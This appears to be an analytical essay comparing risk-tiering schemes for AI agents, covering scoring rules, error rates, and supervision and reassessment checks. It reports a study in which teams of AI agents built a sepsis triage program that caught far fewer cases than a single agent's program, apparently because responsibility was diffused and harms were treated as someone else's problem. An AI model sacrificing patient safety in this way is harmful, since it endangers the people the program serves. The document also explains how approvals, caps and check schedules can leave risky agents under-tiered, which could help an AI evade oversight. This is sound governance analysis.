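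An agent's owner can lower its tier by removing permissions, an option the maker of a melanoma scanner mostly lacks. The tool-using agent scores 3 only for its access to outside systems and the routes by which data can leave. If its owner limited it to internal systems and controlled outputs, it would drop to the middle tier. The autonomous agent's owner would have to fix four dimensions to lower its tier, so fixing only one or two would earn no credit. Critics of the one-out, all-out rule for classifying lakes also complain that it gives no credit for partial improvements.

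### Twelve chances of a false high

Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but each of the 12 dimensions has a 5% chance of getting one by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken 3 is 1 − 0.95^12, so about 46% of such agents end up in the top tier.

If 50 of a company's 1,000 agents are truly high-risk and ARC catches them all, it also places about 437 of the other 950 in the top tier. That tier then holds about 487 agents, of which one in ten belongs there. If the board had to approve them all in a year of monthly meetings, it would consider about 40 at each meeting.

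Groups of agents are misclassified more often than single agents because a group takes the tier of its highest-tier member. Five harmless agents have 60 scores between them. If each score has an independent 5% chance of being a false 3, the chance of at least one false 3 is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

The 5% error rate is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured ARC's actual rate. The result depends heavily on this figure and on whether the errors are independent. In the table, a "shared fault" raises all of an agent's scores together, while different agents' errors remain independent.

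| Errors on each dimension | Harmless agents in the top tier | Share of the top tier that belongs there | Harmless groups of five in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 46% | 10% | 95% |
| 5%, shared fault in half of cases | 25% | 17% | 77% |
| 5%, always a shared fault | 5% | 51% | 23% |
| 1%, independent | 11% | 32% | 45% |

The truth probably lies between the extremes. An assessor can look up whether an agent has long-term memory, so errors on that dimension should be rarer than errors on blast radius, which is a matter of judgement. Some errors will also occur together. An assessor who overestimates an agent's connections to the outside world will probably score both system reach and data egress too high.

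Random error may not be the main source of over-classification. Four of the seven types in ARC's examples reach the top tier without any error. For example, a decision-support tool that only advises a doctor is in the top tier because it reads patient records. That may be right if the main danger is a leak, but a tier set by one dimension brings controls for all twelve, including outside validation of the tool's medical advice, which does little to prevent a leak.

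### A weighted score for banks

Narayanan and Nagaraj wanted to avoid the opposite problem, in which a long list of harmless tools makes an agent look dangerous. Their score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

I is the worst financial or operational harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10. A is its autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T adds up the agent's tools, weighted by what they can do. A tool that only reads internal data counts as 0.5, one that reads external data as 1, one that makes reversible changes as 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes as 5. T can't exceed 20, so the maximum score is 38.

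The tiers are numbered in the opposite order to ARC's. Tier 1 is the highest and starts at 28.5 points, Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and everything below that is Tier 3. Tools can add at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so tool access alone cannot move an agent out of Tier 3.

One example is an agent that indexes a bank's logs and documents through 60 read-only tools, with I = 2 and A = 1. The tools' scores add up to 30, which the cap reduces to 20, so R = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2. Without the cap and the weights, the score would be 32.

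ARC would treat the same agent very differently. The agent would get a 1 for autonomy and for action authority, but at least a 2 for system reach. If any of the documents contain regulated customer data, which seems likely in a bank, it would get a 3 for data sensitivity and be in the top tier. The table adds a hypothetical payment agent with I = 10, four wire-transfer tools, and a person who reads its log once a day (A = 3). The ARC results are inferred from its rubric.

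| Agent | Narayanan and Nagaraj | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Document indexer | 9.2, Tier 3 (lowest) | Tier 3 (highest) if it reads regulated data |
| Payment agent | 26.0, Tier 2 (middle) | Tier 3 (highest) |

Both schemes place the indexer in "Tier 3", but the label has opposite meanings in the two schemes. The disagreement is partly about which harm counts. The weighted scheme gives reading without acting almost the lowest possible impact score, which makes sense if the concern is a bad trade, but less sense if an attacker could trick the indexer into revealing what it has read.

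The payment agent is a more serious problem for the weighted score. It has the highest possible scores for harm and tools, and a reviewer who reads the log a day later can't recall a wire transfer that has already gone through. But its moderate autonomy score keeps it out of the top tier. ARC's rule prevents this kind of offsetting.

Human approval lowers the score even more. With A = 1, no agent can score above 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so an agent that needs approval for every action is always in the lowest tier. This is reasonable if the approver studies each action, but an agent whose approver clicks "yes" 300 times a day is in effect at level 4 or 5.

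### Multiplying risks, and setting a floor

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a preliminary monograph that Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee wrote in a personal capacity, proposes tiering agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. It defines autonomy as the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. It multiplies the three factors because it models expected harm as the product of a harmful action's probability, severity and reach. An agent that books irreversible external payments with little review would therefore rank above one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same underlying model.

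Multiplying the factor scores can reverse ARC's ranking. Suppose each factor gets a score from 1 to 3. An agent with scores of 3, 1 and 1 has a product of 3, while an agent with three 2s has a product of 8. The highest-indicator rule ranks the first agent higher. The product better reflects moderate risks that combine, but one scoring error can lower it more easily. If an agent deserves three 3s and an assessor wrongly gives it a 1 for reach, its product falls from 27 to 9, while its highest score stays at 3.

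*VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, gives an agent a base score from 1 to 10 for autonomy and multiplies it by factors for reversibility, transparency and risk to patients. It also sets minimum tiers, which prevent an apparently low autonomy score or a promise of close supervision from lowering the result too far. These minimums apply the highest-indicator rule only to the few indicators that nobody should be able to offset.

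Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that monitoring can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Either the agent must not hold the permission, they argue, or a separate system without an agent must authorise the action. Their proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action in time, and they acknowledge that review could partly replace prevention if it sometimes succeeded. For the wire transfers in the earlier example, a mandatory approval outside the agent's control would matter more than whether the agent is in the middle or top tier.

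Most of these schemes specify how to combine scores but not what to do when a score is uncertain. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) is an exception. It proposes tiers of access to AI systems, including agents. A system's tier depends on the highest of four indicators: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field of use, and declared purpose together with evidence of safety. The assessor can place a system one tier higher until the developer shows that it is safe. The proposal thus uses both cautious rules. With four independent indicators and the same 5% error rate, 18.5% of harmless systems would reach the top tier, compared with ARC's 46%.

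### When the group is riskier than its members

ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member because a high-risk agent can spread its effects to the others. This works if one member is the source of the danger, but can fail if the danger comes from how the members work together.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In the team, a manager divided the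 work among eight programmers.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, a news recommender had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

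This is evidence that the tier of a team's highest-tier member can be too low for the team as a whole. ARC would probably score each programmer no higher than the single agent, since a programmer handles one part of the system and the single agent handles all of it, yet the team's product was less safe. The manager's score might raise the team's tier, because ARC gives a 2 for supervising other agents and a 3 for orchestrating a fleet. The team is in the top tier if eight programmers count as a fleet, but otherwise its tier may not reflect the extra risk.

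Testing each whole team before assigning its tier would be more reliable than moving every team up one tier, because the gaps ranged from 1 to 59 points and the same model did worst on one task and best on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm, they more often treated it as somebody else's problem. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. The gap shrank to 4 points when they adjusted statistically for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is weaker because the AI model that judged these behaviours from the transcripts knew each run's result in advance, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the explanation fitted consistently for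 only one model.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system. This brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 still trailed by 8 points on the news task. It could therefore be useful for an assessor to ask whether any agent in a group is responsible for the safety of the whole system, which none of ARC's twelve dimensions covers.

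The experiments used only Claude models and were designed to make safety conflict with cost, so ordinary teams may show smaller gaps. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most other models.

Inheritance can also place agents in too high a tier. In the 17-agent bank that Narayanan and Nagaraj simulate, sixteen agents are linked, directly or through other agents, because they use each other's output. Only four are in the scheme's highest tier. If ARC's assessor treated the sixteen as one group, a tool that feeds a status dashboard would get the same tier as the agent that executes trades. ARC doesn't specify where a group ends, and Liu and colleagues list multi-agent systems as a topic for future work.

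The bank scheme keeps each agent's own tier and handles the links between agents separately. If an agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the simulation, a failure of the trading agent blocked six others and left ten running. This contains the damage from a detected failure, but it wouldn't catch nine agents that each pass their own tests and together build an unsafe program.

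ARC's scoring also doesn't account for agents' combined access. One agent might read confidential files but have no way to send them out, while a second can email customers but reads only public data. Each could be in ARC's middle tier, even though together they could leak confidential data. Scoring the pair as a single agent would leave it in the same tier, because the highest score would still be 2. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argue for assessing the whole system because risks in its components can compound.

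Agents can also fail together without communicating. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a bad update to a shared model can affect every agent built on it. An individual agent's tier doesn't reflect whether its failures would coincide with those of other agents. Suppose each of 1,000 low-tier agents has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the company should expect about one a year. If they all come from the shared model, most years pass without a failure, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 agents fail at once.

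### Re-tiering after a change

Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. The Government of Canada gives similar advice and also lists changes to data sources, permissions and the law as reasons to reassess. Neither explains how the person responsible for the tier will find out about these changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose automatic checks of the agent's configuration, its instructions and the version of the underlying model. The last column of the table is inferred from what those checks examine.

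| Change | Who makes it | Would the automatic checks notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool in the agent's configuration | Developer | Yes |
| New standing instructions | Developer | Yes |
| A new version of the model | Supplier | Yes |
| Wider rights for the agent's account in another system | Administrator of that system | Probably not |
| Confidential files in a folder the agent already reads | Any employee | Probably not |
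| Approvers who stop reading what they approve | Approvers | No |

An agent can stay in the same tier even after the bank notices it has a dangerous new tool. If the bank gave the document indexer a wire-transfer tool, its raw tool score would rise from 30 to 35, but the cap that prevents a false alarm over 60 harmless tools would still reduce it to 20. The total would stay at 9.2 unless the business line also raised the impact score manually, with a countersignature from the chief risk officer or a delegate.

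Changing one supervision setting, by contrast, can move an agent from the lowest tier to the highest. For example, an agent with I = 9 and two wire-transfer tools scores 0.6 × 9 + 4 = 9.4 while a person approves every action, which puts it in the lowest tier. If somebody turns off the approvals and all other review, it scores 0.6 × 45 + 4 = 31, which puts it in the highest.

The proposed checks are also least frequent in the lowest tier, where they may matter most. By default, the system compares an agent's instructions with the approved version at every use in the highest tier, but only weekly in the lowest. An agent whose new instructions should raise its tier could run for days under its old tier. Checking for changes takes much less work than validating an agent, so there is little reason to make the frequency of checks depend on a tier that may be out of date.

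Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme suspends an agent when its underlying model changes, until the agent passes its tests again. This is stricter than assigning a provisional higher tier. It also takes a lot of work, because people must read at least 10% of the sample reasoning records used to set a new baseline. By default, that is 50 records for each agent in the highest tier, 20 in the middle and 5 in the lowest. If all seventeen agents in the example ran on one model, each new version would require people to read 355 records while the agents were suspended. Because new models arrive every few months, a bank would be tempted to stay on an old version even if the new one were safer.

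### Evidence and official guidance

No published study appears to compare any of these schemes' tiers with real harm. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently. Agreement between assessors is untested, as it is for the 2026 laboratory method. In a simulation on artificial data, Narayanan and Nagaraj confirmed that failures spread only to dependent agents and that a monitor detected large, deliberate changes in reasoning. They could not use the simulation to check whether agents in the highest tier do more harm than those in the lowest.

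A company could begin such a test by recording every agent's scores at approval and counting incidents afterwards. It would have to account for safeguards, because strong ones might keep incidents low in the top tier even if the scheme had sorted the agents perfectly. It should also keep all twelve scores, not just the tier, so it can compare the highest-indicator rule with a sum or a product on the same agents.

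China has come closer than any other government to setting tiers for agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three national bodies jointly issued guidelines in May. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes tiered governance based on an agent's use and potential impact. Agents in sensitive sectors face measures such as registration, testing and recalls, while those for entertainment or office work are subject mainly to self-assessment and industry rules. The guidelines contain no scores, and the authorities still have to decide which uses to permit in the sensitive sectors. China Briefing reports that a Chinese standards committee published a draft method in July for grading the security of AI applications in general.

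Canada and Singapore each describe four levels of agent autonomy, which do not measure how much harm an agent could cause. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance in May 2026. According to TechInformed, the guidance advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy. This is in effect a rule for handling uncertainty without tiers, since an agent gets wider powers only after experience with narrower ones.

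The Chinese guidelines also suggest sorting decisions, instead of whole agents, into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. IMDA similarly describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. An office agent could then read calendars freely but need a person's approval for large payments, so one dangerous ability wouldn't put everything else it does under the strictest controls. The limits have to cover totals as well as single actions, because an agent with only a $1,000 limit per payment could send $9,000 in ten payments of $900 without approval.
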